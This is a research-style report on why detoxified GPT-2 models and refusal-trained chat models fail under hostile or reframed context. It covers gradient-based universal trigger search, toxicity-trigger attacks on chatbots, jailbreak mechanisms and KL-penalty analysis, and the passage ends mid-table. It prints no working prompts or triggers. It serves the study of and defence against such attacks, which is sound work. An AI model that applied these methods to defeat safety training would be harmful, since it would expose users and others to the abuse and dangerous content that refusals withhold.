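# Early detoxification failures and later jailbreaks of refusal-trained models: what carries over and what does not

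## Toxic continuations and harmful requests

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next from the text so far. Such models learn from large amounts of writing, much of it from the web, so they can reproduce slurs, threats and instructions for hurting people. Between 2019 and 2021 researchers worked on *detoxification*, meaning any method intended to make a model's text less toxic. Since 2022 developers of chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude have relied on *refusal training*, in which they fine-tune the model (train it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples) until it declines requests they judge harmful.

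Detoxified models and refusal-trained chat models seem to fail in the same way. Detoxified models wrote clean text after most openings but returned to abuse after others. Chat models refused a plainly worded request, then granted it when a user framed it differently. In this report, *context override* means that a suppressed behaviour returns because the surrounding text has changed, while the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) have stayed the same. If the two failures have one cause, the tests and remedies developed for detoxification should be of some use on chat models. Otherwise, much of the reasoning borrowed from that earlier work is unreliable.

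### How a base model continues a text

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, a model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it picks one, usually at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. During pretraining, the first phase of training, the model gets the opening of a book, a news article or a forum conversation, and training adjusts its weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, calls a model with only this training a *base model*. The short account of Anthropic's *persona selection model* compares a base model to a very sophisticated autocomplete. A *continuation* is the text a model produces to follow a given opening, or prefix.

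Pretraining rewards only accurate prediction. Hostile text on the web is often followed by more hostility, so that is often the accurate prediction. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) measured this effect in *RealToxicityPrompts* by drawing 25 continuations for each of about 100,000 sentence openings from web pages. With OpenAI's GPT-3, the *toxicity probability*, which is the share of openings with at least one toxic continuation among the 25, was 87% for toxic openings and 50% for harmless ones. CTRL, a model that users could set to write in the style of Wikipedia, did only slightly better on that setting, at 82% and 44%.

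The researchers made the openings by cutting real sentences in half, and in those human-written sentences the toxicity of the two halves was very slightly anti-correlated. This may be partly because they picked equal numbers of sentences from four bands of toxicity. Still, within this set, the models kept up a hostile tone more consistently than the people who wrote the sentences.

### What a toxicity score measures

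In these results, "toxic" is defined by the output of Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw has run since 2017. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Its classifier, trained on comments labelled by people, gives a short text a *toxicity score* between 0 and 1. Gehman and colleagues counted continuations scoring 0.5 or higher as toxic and interpreted the score as a probability. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) dispute that interpretation in *Bye Bye Perspective API*. Jigsaw normalised the scores against an artificial collection, half toxic and half not, so a score of 0.7 does not correspond to a rate of toxicity in any real body of text.

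Their review of 241 papers lists other faults. The classifier scores text in isolation, so the same words get the same score regardless of who says them to whom. It misses hatred that depends on background knowledge and flags reclaimed slurs too often; in Jigsaw's own early tests, it rated "I am a gay man" as toxic. Jigsaw also retrained the classifier without announcing every change, and when other researchers later rescored the openings in RealToxicityPrompts, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. Such changes affect comparisons within one paper less than comparisons between papers. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service ends on 31 December 2026, after which nobody will be able to repeat the measurements.

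Even a perfect toxicity score would miss some dangerous text, because it measures rudeness. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI's o3 model answered a dry technical question about igniting a pyrotechnic material with usable figures, in an equally dry tone. A detector of rude comments would have nothing to flag in such an answer. It could, however, give a high score to a comic insult that somebody asked for and that hurt nobody. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, at first had raters mark outputs as "potentially harmful", but stopped because the raters had to speculate too much about how the text would be used.

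### From base model to chat model

A base model does not reliably do what a user asks. When Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3 an instruction in French to write a story about a time-travelling frog, it produced more writing assignments, a reasonable continuation of such a page. Their remedy, InstructGPT, set the pattern for later chat models. They began with instruction tuning, in which contractors wrote good answers to prompts and the researchers trained GPT-3 to reproduce them. Next, the contractors ranked several answers to the same prompt, and a separate reward model learned to predict the rankings. Finally, the researchers trained the main model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly, a method called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF.

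RLHF usually includes a KL penalty, a deduction from the reward that grows as the model's token probabilities drift from those it started with. The penalty stops the model from earning high scores with strange text, and it also discourages any change that brings no reward. *Direct preference optimization*, or DPO, uses no separate reward model. It trains on pairs of answers, making the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one, with the starting model as the reference. Chat models also use a template, special marker tokens that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. A user's instruction inside that template is a *request*, which the model may carry out or decline. The answer is still, strictly speaking, a continuation of the template and the request in it, and the argument for a common cause depends heavily on that fact.

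None of this produces refusals by itself. Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first in training, and when they told InstructGPT to be toxic, it wrote much more toxic text than GPT-3 did. Refusal training adds harmful requests to the data and makes declining the right response to them. In the form Yuan and colleagues describe, it trains the model either to comply fully or to refuse outright. The resulting refusals are very uniform. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful instructions, and 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Since GPT-5, OpenAI has scored the content of the answer instead, so the comply-or-refuse description fits older models best.

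A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a refusal-trained model to produce what its developers trained it to withhold. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) describe an attacker who has a prompt asking for forbidden material and submits an altered version of it. The attack succeeds if the model gives an on-topic answer to the original prompt. Wei et al. did not grade the answers for accuracy, so they measured whether the model answered, unlike a toxicity score, which rates how toxic the wording is.

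### One insult in both settings

Suppose a base model receives the half-sentence "Anyone who parks across two spaces is a complete and utter". Suppose also that a user tells a chat model that his brother parks across two spaces, and asks for an insult to put in the brother's birthday card.

| | Detoxifying the base model | Refusal-training the chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Training material | Ordinary documents, in which nobody has asked the model for anything | Requests, each with an answer |
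| What the developer scores | How toxic the text is | Whether the answer complies or declines, as the rules for that request require |
| Intended change | Milder words become more probable after this half-sentence and after every other opening | Refusals become more probable after forbidden requests, and this request is not one of them |

The left-hand column describes detoxification by further pretraining on non-toxic documents. Other methods leave the weights alone and change how tokens are chosen. A word filter, for example, sets the probability of listed swearwords to zero. Either method counts as successful if it lowers the toxicity score, and an insult in a birthday card raises that score as much as an insult from a bully.

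An insult may be the correct answer from a chat model. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, gives the example of a short, balding computer science professor who asks the model to roast him. The approved reply jokes about his height and hairline, and the document marks a refusal as a violation. In another example, a user asks for new taunts to use on a schoolmate he bullies for being gay, and the model should decline. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the rule against abuse is a default that a user can generally override by asking to be roasted, while no user can override the limits on help with a bomb. Detoxification and refusal training both aim to prevent slurs, but detoxification would also suppress the jokes about the professor's hairline, which refusal training should allow. A toxicity score gives no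 guidance on whether to refuse a politely worded recipe for a weapon.

### Three meanings of "shallow"

Researchers often explain jailbreaks by calling safety training shallow. The word covers three different claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

*Shallow in the weights* means that training has changed the model's weights only a little, leaving the harmful ability in place. The evidence for this is indirect. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers, and after six training steps the share of harmful requests it answered had risen from 1.5% to 87.9%. Six steps are unlikely to have moved the weights far, but the researchers measured the model's outputs, not how far its weights moved. The original training could also have changed the weights a lot and still have been easy to undo.

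Training is *shallow in the output* when it has changed the model's probabilities mainly for the first few tokens of an answer, which is how Qi and colleagues use the word "shallow". They compared chat models with their base versions, token by token along harmful answers, and found most of the difference at the very start. When they began the base Llama-2 model's answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers dropped from 68.6% to 2.1% without any safety training, because a base model continues a refusal just as it continues an insult.

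*Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) attributes the pattern partly to the KL penalty, which favours changing the model as little as possible, while *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) points to models' tendency to continue a text as it began. *ShallowDefend* (2026) also describes current safety training as shallow in this sense, but reports a method that avoids the pattern. The model assesses the request before replying, and the changes spread across that assessment.

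*Shallow in coverage* means the protection holds only in contexts like those used in training. Wei and colleagues call this mismatched generalization. Pretraining includes far more kinds of text than safety training, so a model may be able to follow requests in an unusual format without having been trained to refuse harmful ones in that format. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about more recent training, and OpenAI concedes that no training process can cover every context.

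A model can be shallow in one sense but not another. For example, it might maintain its refusal from the first token to the last in English but fail in a language its safety training left out. Detoxification by further pretraining adjusts predictions at every position in a document, so there is little reason to expect its effects to concentrate in the first few tokens. If models detoxified this way were shallow, it was probably in their weights or their coverage, and the best-known finding about chat models cannot simply be applied to the models of 2020.

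### A shared cause, a shared symptom or a resemblance

The two failures have a *shared cause* if the same feature of training produces both. A remedy that works on that feature in one setting should then help in the other. They have only a *shared symptom* if context override occurs in both but through different mechanisms. In that case, experience with detoxification would be a good reason to expect jailbreaks but would offer little help in stopping them. The likeness is a *resemblance only* if it disappears when measured, because rude continuations and answers to forbidden requests are too different for one test to capture both.

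The argument for continuity is that detoxification and refusal training both merely make certain outputs less probable in certain contexts, so another context can make them probable again. Against this, one can argue that refusal training teaches a model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones and decline the harmful ones, which detoxification never did, and that jailbreaks are failures of that judgement.

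## What detoxification achieved from 2019 to 2021, and how context undid it

Both arguments start from the same experiments, most of them on GPT-2, a base model that OpenAI released in 2019. Some researchers searched for text that would make GPT-2 produce abuse. Others measured how often it produced abuse after ordinary sentences from the web, then tried to lower that rate. Their methods varied widely in effectiveness, but with all of them, much of the abuse returned when the prompt was hostile.

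### How to find a universal trigger

A *universal trigger* is a token sequence that causes the same failure whatever text it is combined with. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for finding one. Let f be the model, a the trigger, t an ordinary input and y the output the attacker wants. The loss L shrinks as the model's output gets closer to y. The attacker looks for the a that minimises the average of L(y, f(a; t)) over the inputs t in a dataset, where (a; t) means the trigger followed by the input. A sequence that works for only one input does badly on this average.

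GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so there are more than 10²⁸ possible triggers of six tokens, far too many to try. Wallace and colleagues used gradients to narrow the search. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, its embedding, and the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would change if those numbers changed slightly. An attacker can only swap whole tokens, but the gradient can still be used to estimate how a swap would change the loss. If e is the embedding of the current token and e′ that of a candidate, the estimated change is (e′ − e) · ∇L, with the gradient ∇L averaged over a batch of inputs. Computing this for the whole vocabulary takes less computation than running the model once.

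For GPT-2, the search started with "a" repeated six times. At each position, it ranked the vocabulary by the estimate, tested the 100 best candidates on the model itself, and kept the one with the lowest loss. It stopped when no replacement lowered the loss.

A model that continues text fluently will not produce the same sentence after every input, so the researchers targeted a type of content instead. They wrote thirty short racist statements and searched for a trigger that made all of them more probable. At first they also averaged over samples of user text, but they got similar results without it.

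The search returned a nonsensical string. Wallace and colleagues used this trigger to prompt the smallest GPT-2 (117 million parameters), generated 100 passages, and sorted them by hand. They judged 98% to be racial or offensive and 63% to be explicitly racist. When they prompted the model with only the name of the ethnic group that appears in the trigger, 2% of passages were explicitly racist. The trigger also worked on the 345-million-parameter version, which the search had not used, and 58% of that model's passages were explicitly racist.

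These numbers are less precise than they look. The researchers acknowledged that such labels are highly subjective, and the shares they list for the smaller model's four categories add up to 110%. They generated the 100 passages from the trigger alone, with no user text after it, so the counts measure how strong the trigger is as a prompt by itself. The evidence that it works in front of any text is a handful of printed examples.

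### Ordinary sentence openings

RealToxicityPrompts consists of text that people really wrote, unlike nonsense strings, which few users would type by accident. Gehman and colleagues took sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and split them in half. About 2% of the documents in that collection score as toxic, but the researchers sampled equally from four bands of toxicity, so the set has a far higher proportion of hostile sentences than the web does. It contains 21,744 toxic openings and 77,272 non-toxic ones, averaging about twelve tokens. The models continued each opening with up to 20 tokens.

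Besides toxicity probability, the researchers reported *expected maximum toxicity*, the highest score among an opening's 25 continuations, averaged over all openings. For GPT-2 it was 0.51 after non-toxic openings and 0.75 after toxic ones. Both measures describe the worst of 25 attempts, so a user who reads one continuation will usually see something milder. GPT-2's toxicity probability after non-toxic openings was 48%, but if every such opening carried the same risk, only about 2.6% of individual continuations would have to be toxic to produce that figure.

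### Five ways to make GPT-2 less toxic

Gehman and colleagues tested two methods that train the model further and three that only change how it picks tokens.

*Further pretraining* continued GPT-2's ordinary training on about 150,000 documents, the least toxic 2% of the web collection. For comparison, another copy was trained on a similar number of the most toxic documents.

For *control tokens*, the researchers trained the model in the same way on a random sample of documents, each beginning with a label that marked it as toxic or non-toxic. To generate text, they put the non-toxic label before the opening, hoping the model had learned what sort of text follows that label.

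*Vocabulary shifting* learns how strongly each token is associated with toxic and non-toxic documents, then adds a bonus or penalty to the token's score before the model picks the next token. The adjustment is the same in every context. A cruder method, the word filter, blocks a list of swearwords and slurs.

The most elaborate method was PPLM, which *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) introduced for steering text towards any chosen topic or sentiment. PPLM leaves the weights alone and alters the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading the text so far. Before each new token, a small classifier uses those activations to estimate whether the passage is becoming toxic. PPLM calculates how to change the stored activations to lower that estimate, makes the change in several small steps and recomputes the next-token probabilities.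 On its own, this procedure would soon produce gibberish that the classifier rates as non-toxic, so two further terms keep the altered probabilities close to the original model's. One is a KL penalty like the one in RLHF, but applied during generation. Gehman and colleagues measured 14 seconds per continuation with PPLM, compared with 0.2 seconds for plain GPT-2.

The table gives the toxicity probabilities they measured. "No opening" means that the model started from an empty page.

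| Method | No opening | Non-toxic opening | Toxic opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, unchanged | 33% | 48% | 88% |
| Further pretraining, non-toxic text | 9% | 23% | 59% |
| Further pretraining, toxic text | 93% | 77% | 96% |
| Control token | 26% | 44% | 84% |
| Vocabulary shifting | 31% | 39% | 80% |
| Word filter | 27% | 43% | 81% |
| PPLM (10 continuations per opening, not 25) | 5% | 17% | 49% |

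The control token and the word filter achieved very little. Even with every listed swearword blocked, GPT-2 still produced something toxic after 81% of toxic openings, so most of the problem did not depend on those words. Further pretraining did much better and barely reduced the model's ability to predict ordinary web text.

### What a hostile opening did to a detoxified model

After further pretraining on non-toxic text, GPT-2 looked fairly safe without a prompt, scoring 9% for toxicity. A toxic prompt raised the score to 59%, above the 48% that the original GPT-2 scored with a harmless prompt, so the choice of prompt mattered more than the treatment. This is an example of context override, because the treated model's weights were the same with and without the toxic prompt.

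Detoxification may have worked about equally well in every context, but toxic openings raised the risk so much that the improvement looked smaller. After further pretraining, toxicity probability fell by three quarters with no opening, by half with non-toxic openings and by only a third with toxic ones. This measure is the chance that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic, so when it starts near 100%, even a large drop in the risk per continuation lowers it only a little. If we again assume that all openings of one kind carry the same risk, GPT-2's 88% after toxic openings corresponds to about 8.1% of individual continuations being toxic, and the 59% after further pretraining to about 3.5%. For non-toxic openings, the figures are 2.6% and 1.0%. On this assumption, which is certainly too simple, further pretraining prevented about 60% of toxic continuations in both cases, and a toxic opening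 roughly tripled the risk with or without it.

Gehman and colleagues were less sure what was happening inside the model, but suggested that it might have memorised toxic text during its original training, or that toxic examples might stand out and be harder to unlearn. The amount of data is also relevant. GPT-2 originally learned from about eight million documents, of which an estimated 4.3%, or roughly 340,000, were toxic. Further pretraining added only 150,000 clean ones.

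The researchers found 327 openings that drew at least one continuation scoring 0.9 or higher from every model, including the detoxified ones, and 1,225 that did so from all five models without detoxification. Many of these openings were toxic themselves. Others were innocuous but ended in an opening quotation mark, or partway through a stock phrase beginning "full of". These contain no abuse to imitate, but abusive words are likely to come next. The 327 are only about a third of one percent of the collection, but nobody had searched for openings that would have this effect.

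### How good was PPLM?

PPLM has the best results in the table, but they are not comparable with the others. Because the method was so slow, Gehman and colleagues used only a tenth of the openings and drew only 10 continuations for each, and fewer draws mean fewer chances to fail. Depending on the mix of easy and hard openings, a rate of 17% with 10 draws could be anywhere from 17% to 37% with 25. For toxic openings, the range is 49% to 81%. The results for further pretraining, 23% and 59%, fall inside those ranges, so the experiment does not establish which method was better. PPLM also ran on a larger version of GPT-2 and chose each token from the ten most probable, while the other methods drew from a wider set.

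*DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison on non-toxic openings with an even larger GPT-2 and 25 continuations for every method. PPLM scored 51.8%, almost the same as the untreated model's 52.0%, while further pretraining scored 36.0%. The number of continuations cannot fully explain PPLM's result, since it could have raised the rate to 37% at most. The model was also larger, tokens were chosen differently and the toxicity classifier had been retrained, and any of these changes could have weakened PPLM.

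Two other groups got results in between. In *Leashing the Inner Demons*, Xu, He and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 the 5,000 most toxic openings in RealToxicityPrompts, and PPLM lowered the average toxicity score only from 49 to 46 on a 100-point scale. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tested a different model in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. PPLM cut its toxicity probability from 44% to 25% after non-toxic openings, but only from 87% to 76% after toxic ones. PPLM is known as the strongest early method mainly because of the one experiment that gave it fewer chances to fail.

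### Steering with a second language model

Later methods also left the original weights unchanged but were faster and more effective. They used a second language model to identify which next tokens were leading towards abusive text.

*GeDi* (2020) guides a language model with a second model that can predict text under either of two labels, such as toxic and non-toxic. For each possible next token, it compares the passage's probability under each label and uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the passage is toxic. It then shifts the main model's probabilities towards tokens that make the passage less likely to be toxic. The second model is trained with ordinary next-token prediction plus a term that rewards telling the two labels apart.

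For their method, DExperts, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned two small language models, an "expert" on comments that no annotator had marked as toxic and an "anti-expert" on comments that at least half had. The method samples each token from softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻)), where z, z⁺ and z⁻ are the scores that the main model, the expert and the anti-expert give to the possible next tokens. Softmax converts scores into probabilities, and α sets the strength of the correction. A token's score stays the same if the expert and anti-expert score it equally, and falls if the anti-expert scores it higher.

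In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, GeDi lowered toxicity probability from 52.0% to 21.7%, and DExperts lowered it to 12.8%. GeDi's text was noticeably less fluent. DExperts also worked on a small version of GPT-3 available to the researchers only through OpenAI's interface, lowering the probability from 51.5% to 11.1%. When people compared pairs of continuations, they rated DExperts as the less toxic one only 10% more often than GPT-2, presumably because most of GPT-2's continuations after harmless openings were already inoffensive.

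All these tests used non-toxic openings, so they do not measure context override. The same paper contains a close parallel, in which Liu and colleagues used DExperts to make text more positive in sentiment. About 94% of the continuations were positive after neutral openings, but only about 36% were positive after openings that nearly always led GPT-2 to negative text. GPT-2 alone produced no positive continuations after those openings, so DExperts helped a great deal, but it still failed most of the time.

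Two other methods obtained the contrast from the model's own undesired behaviour. *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing* (2021) describes an algorithm that computes each token's probability twice, once normally and once with added text that encourages the undesired behaviour. It then lowers the probability of tokens that the encouragement made more likely. The paper reports that this reduces bias but does not eliminate it. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller GPT-2 on toxic text that GPT-2 had written after toxic openings, then used the smaller model to demote the tokens it favoured. This cut the average toxicity score after the most toxic openings from 49 to 26. Neither method would work without what the model has learned about abusive language.

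### Low scores and human judgement

Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind reduced automatically measured toxicity to nearly zero. They trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters from scratch on a large collection of web text and tried PPLM, training-data filtering and output filtering, separately and together. The strictest data filter removed every document with a toxicity score above 0.05, which left 22% of the collection. To filter the output, they had the model write up to four continuations and used the first that a separate classifier rated almost certainly harmless. If none met that standard, they used the least toxic of the four.

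Filtering the training data is the most radical of these, because the model is never trained on the removed documents. Even so, the strictly filtered model had a toxicity probability of 41% after toxic openings, compared with 87% for the unfiltered one. Some of that 41% is probably classifier error, but a model can apparently continue an abusive sentence with more abuse without having been trained on openly abusive documents. Adding the output filter lowered the toxicity probability to 8% after toxic openings and 1% after non-toxic ones.

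The researchers then tested whether such low automatic scores still matched human judgment. At least three people rated each of 300 continuations per method, a sample that deliberately included many with high automatic scores. After the researchers corrected for the extra high-scoring samples, methods with lower automatic scores generally also produced text that people found less toxic on average.

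Among continuations that Perspective API scored above 0.75, people judged far fewer to be toxic than the scores implied, and the gap widened as detoxification became stronger. With the strongest combinations, most of the continuations that the classifier flagged were false alarms. Any imperfect detector should show this pattern, because as real cases disappear, its mistakes make up a growing share of what it flags. Some mistakes came from cutting the text off after a fixed number of tokens, which can turn the beginning of a harmless word into a rude one. Many others involved identity terms. The word "gay" appeared in 30% of the strictly filtered model's continuations that scored above 0.5.

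"Reduced toxicity" in this literature therefore supports only a limited claim. A large fall in the score, such as from 87% to 8%, very likely means that readers would find less abuse. A fall from 2% to 1% may mean only that the model has learned to avoid the classifier's mistakes, and the filtering also made models worse at writing about minorities. Neither result is strong evidence of how a model would behave after prompts unlike those in the test.

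### Attacks on models that had a defence

RealToxicityPrompts takes its prompts from natural text, and nobody chose them to defeat a particular model. Wallace and colleagues searched for an attack, but against a GPT-2 with no defence. Neither experiment tested a detoxified model against someone looking for its weak points, as people do when they jailbreak a chat model.

The nearest test was to reuse old triggers. Dathathri and colleagues generated ten with code released by Wallace and colleagues. On plain GPT-2, 63.6% of the resulting passages were toxic. Under PPLM the figure was 4.6%, about the same as for ordinary prompts. Xu and colleagues later tried the same ten triggers on their own method and also got 4.6%. PPLM did far better here than against the most toxic natural openings, probably because a trigger is fitted closely to one model's probabilities. Changing those probabilities makes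 the trigger less effective, whereas a sentence full of abuse makes almost any model more likely to produce abuse. Neither study ran a new trigger search with the defence switched on, so the result is weak evidence of how it would fare against an attacker who knows of it.

Research on chatbots, which were built for small talk and not trained to refuse requests, came somewhat closer. In *Robust Conversational Agents against Imperceptible Toxicity Triggers*, Mehrabi, Beirami and colleagues (2022) attacked DialoGPT, a version of GPT-2 trained on online conversations. They noted that nonsensical triggers are easy to detect because a language model assigns them very low probability. So they searched for single trigger words, had the chatbot write several complete remarks around them, and sent the most toxic remark. People rated these remarks as more fluent and relevant than nonsensical triggers,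 and about 20% of the remarks drew a toxic reply.

Their defence runs a toxicity classifier on the chatbot's reply. If the reply is toxic, the software identifies the word responsible, finds the word in the user's message that did most to cause it, hides that word from the model and generates a new reply. According to the defence's own classifier, this stopped every attack. However, the researchers had selected the automated attacks against the undefended chatbot and replayed them, so those attacks were not adapted to the defence. The researchers then applied one round of the defence to GPT-2 on RealToxicityPrompts, where it looked much better when scored by its own classifier than by two others. The number of toxic continuations fell by 81% according to its own classifier, 31% according to Perspective API and 23% according to the third classifier.

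Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2022), in *Why So Toxic?*, looked for harmless messages that draw toxic replies. They sent posts from 4chan's politics board to BlenderBot, a chatbot its developers had fine-tuned on friendly, empathetic conversation. By their counts, about 11% of toxic posts and 7% of non-toxic ones got a toxic reply. They then trained GPT-2 to write more messages like the harmless ones that had drawn toxic replies, and tried these on chatbots not used in the training. Between 3% and 11% succeeded, depending on the chatbot and the version of the attack. A safety filter cut the rate to between 0.5% and 4%, but made the chatbots much less useful.

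Only He and Glass (2019), in *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, repeated the search against a model while they were defending it. They used small chatbots of an older design and a list of 500 malicious sentences, mostly short insults and threats. For each sentence, an algorithm searched for an input that would make the chatbot likely to produce it. Whenever the search succeeded, they trained the chatbot to be less likely to give that reply to that input, mixing in normal conversation to preserve its ability to converse. They repeated the search and training for 20 rounds.

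On a chatbot trained with film and television subtitles, the search succeeded for 41% of the listed sentences before detoxification training and 6% after it. For a second list of similar sentences not used in that training, success fell from 37% to 12%, and to 6% when the researchers added paraphrases of the first list to the training. On technical-support conversations, with the largest set of paraphrases, the search never succeeded for the second list. The chatbots' ordinary replies hardly changed.

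This result is the best early evidence that training can withstand a new search, and it counts against the idea that a new context will always bring back a suppressed behaviour. But the test was small, and its conditions favoured the training. The search had to make the chatbot likely to produce one exact sentence from a list, and the sentences on the second list were similar to those on the first. Wallace and colleagues had a much easier target because any racist text from GPT-2 was enough.

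## The case for continuity: training lowers a probability that context can raise

The continuity argument holds that toxic openings and jailbreaks work the same way, as contexts that raise the probability of harmful text after training has lowered it. The argument has three premises. First, pretraining on web text leaves a model able to write abuse and answer dangerous questions, and inclined to do so wherever such text is the likely continuation. Second, later training keeps the model close to its pretrained version, so it weakens these tendencies without removing them. Third, the preceding text strongly affects what a model writes next. If all three hold, a strong enough context should cancel the effects of later training.

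The GPT-2 experiments support the premises about pretraining and context. Whether the premise about later training holds depends on the method. It applies to RLHF with a KL penalty, and *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such penalties as part of most practical methods of this kind. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping training early. Early stopping also keeps a model near its starting point, so the premise still holds, but a formula derived from the penalty is then only approximate.

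### What KL-penalised training aims for

For a prompt x, let p₀(y|x) be the probability that the pretrained model, here called the reference model, gives to the output y. Let r(x, y) be the reward for that output, and let β set the strength of the KL penalty. Training looks for the distribution p that maximises

Σ p(y|x) · r(x, y) − β Σ p(y|x) · log[p(y|x) / p₀(y|x)]

where both sums run over all possible outputs. The first sum is the average reward, and the second is the KL divergence from the reference model. Moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

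−β Σ p(y|x) · log[p(y|x) / (p₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β))]

The products p₀ · exp(r/β) do not add up to one, but dividing them by their total, Z(x), makes a proper distribution:

p₁(y|x) = p₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The objective is now −β times the KL divergence of p from p₁, plus a constant. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so p = p₁ maximizes the objective.

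Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read this formula as a Bayesian update in which the pretrained model supplies the prior and the reward supplies the evidence. Their running example is a reward that gives low values to offensive sentences, so the formula applies to detoxification as naturally as to refusal training. DPO aims for the same optimum. The formula describes only where training would end if it succeeded completely, and Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that it does not explain some regularities others have found during RLHF.

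The exponential of a finite number is never zero, so any output with nonzero probability under the reference model also has nonzero probability at the optimum. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states this as a corollary. Training of this kind can make an output extremely rare, but it cannot reduce its probability to zero.

### A worked example

Now divide the outputs into a bad class and a good class. For a detoxified model these could be toxic and non-toxic continuations, and for a chat model, harmful answers and refusals. Suppose that every output in a class earns the same reward. If we add up p₁ over each class and divide one total by the other, Z(x) cancels, and taking logarithms gives

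log-odds of the bad class after training = log-odds under the reference model − (reward gap)/β

The log-odds of a probability p are log[p/(1 − p)], which is zero when p is 50%. The reward gap is the good class's reward minus the bad class's. The last term, the reward gap divided by β, is the *penalty on bad outputs*. It differs from the KL penalty and grows as the KL penalty gets weaker.

Suppose the reference model produces a bad output half the time after some prompt, and the penalty on bad outputs is 5. Training lowers the log-odds from 0 to −5, a probability of about 0.7%. Suppose another context raises the reference probability to 99%, or log-odds of about 4.6. With the same penalty, the trained model's log-odds are about −0.4, and it produces a bad output about 40% of the time.

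| Reference model | After training, penalty 5 | After training, penalty 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7% | 0.005% |
| 90% | 5.7% | 0.04% |
| 99% | 40% | 0.4% |
| 99.9% | 87% | 4.3% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 31% |

A tester who tried only the 50% prompt would see one bad output in 150 and might call the model safe. Doubling the penalty helps a great deal, but a more extreme context still overcomes it.

Training reduced bad outputs more in the hostile context, by 59 percentage points from a reference probability of 99%, compared with 49 points from 50%. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that, for each query, the gain in average reward equals the strength of the KL penalty times a measure of the distance between the base and trained models. In the example, training gains more reward and moves the model further in the hostile context, but the model still gives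 bad outputs there 40% of the time.

### Does the penalty stay the same?

The example assumes that the penalty on bad outputs stays at 5 even when the context raises the reference model's log-odds by 4.6. If the penalty had also risen by 4.6, to 9.6, the trained model would have produced bad outputs only 0.7% of the time, the same as without the hostile context.

The derivation allows the penalty to vary with the prompt. The reward r(x, y) depends on the prompt as well as the output, and *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves the result by solving the problem separately for each prompt. A reward that penalised harmful answers more heavily in contexts that invite them would produce a model that context could not override. The continuity argument therefore needs a further claim about how training generalises. Developers train on a limited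 range of contexts, and the penalty a model learns there must carry over to other contexts without growing when they invite harmful answers more strongly. The formula does not imply this, but it is plausible, because a grader has no obvious reason to score the same harmful answer lower when the prompt is more tempting.

Someone who thinks jailbreaks are failures of judgement can use the same equation. Suppose a user disguises a harmful request, and the reference model still has a 50% chance of answering it. If the chat model no longer detects that the request is harmful, the penalty could shrink from 5 to 0.4, and the chat model would again give a harmful answer 40% of the time.

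Xie, Gao and colleagues (2024) hold a view of this kind in *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem*. They point out that any fine-tuned model is the optimum for some reward, namely one proportional to log(p₁/p₀). So if the penalty may differ from prompt to prompt, the equation is always true and no experiment could refute it. But experiments can test whether the penalty stays constant. Xie and colleagues define a quantity that amounts to the penalty for one harmless and one harmful answer to the same prompt. They attribute jailbreaks to this quantity falling to zero or below for prompts unlike those in training.

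One could test the two readings by giving the same jailbreaks to a chat model and its base version. If the penalty is constant, a jailbreak should raise the log-odds of a harmful answer by the same amount in both models. If the jailbreak works by hiding the harm, the log-odds should hardly change in the base model and should rise towards the base model's level in the chat model. The result could also depend on the jailbreak. Asking a model to begin its reply by agreeing, which Wei and colleagues class under competing objectives, probably makes a harmful answer more likely in a base model too. It is much less clear why putting the request into an unusual encoding would have that effect.

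### A rough check on the detoxification results

The 2020 experiments on GPT-2 allow this kind of test because Gehman and colleagues ran the treated and untreated models on the same openings. If we again treat all openings of one kind as equally risky, we can convert their figures to rates per continuation and calculate how far each method lowered the log-odds.

| Method | Reduction in log-odds, non-toxic openings | Reduction in log-odds, toxic openings |
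|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining, non-toxic text | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Vocabulary shifting | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Word filter | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Control token | 0.12 | 0.15 |

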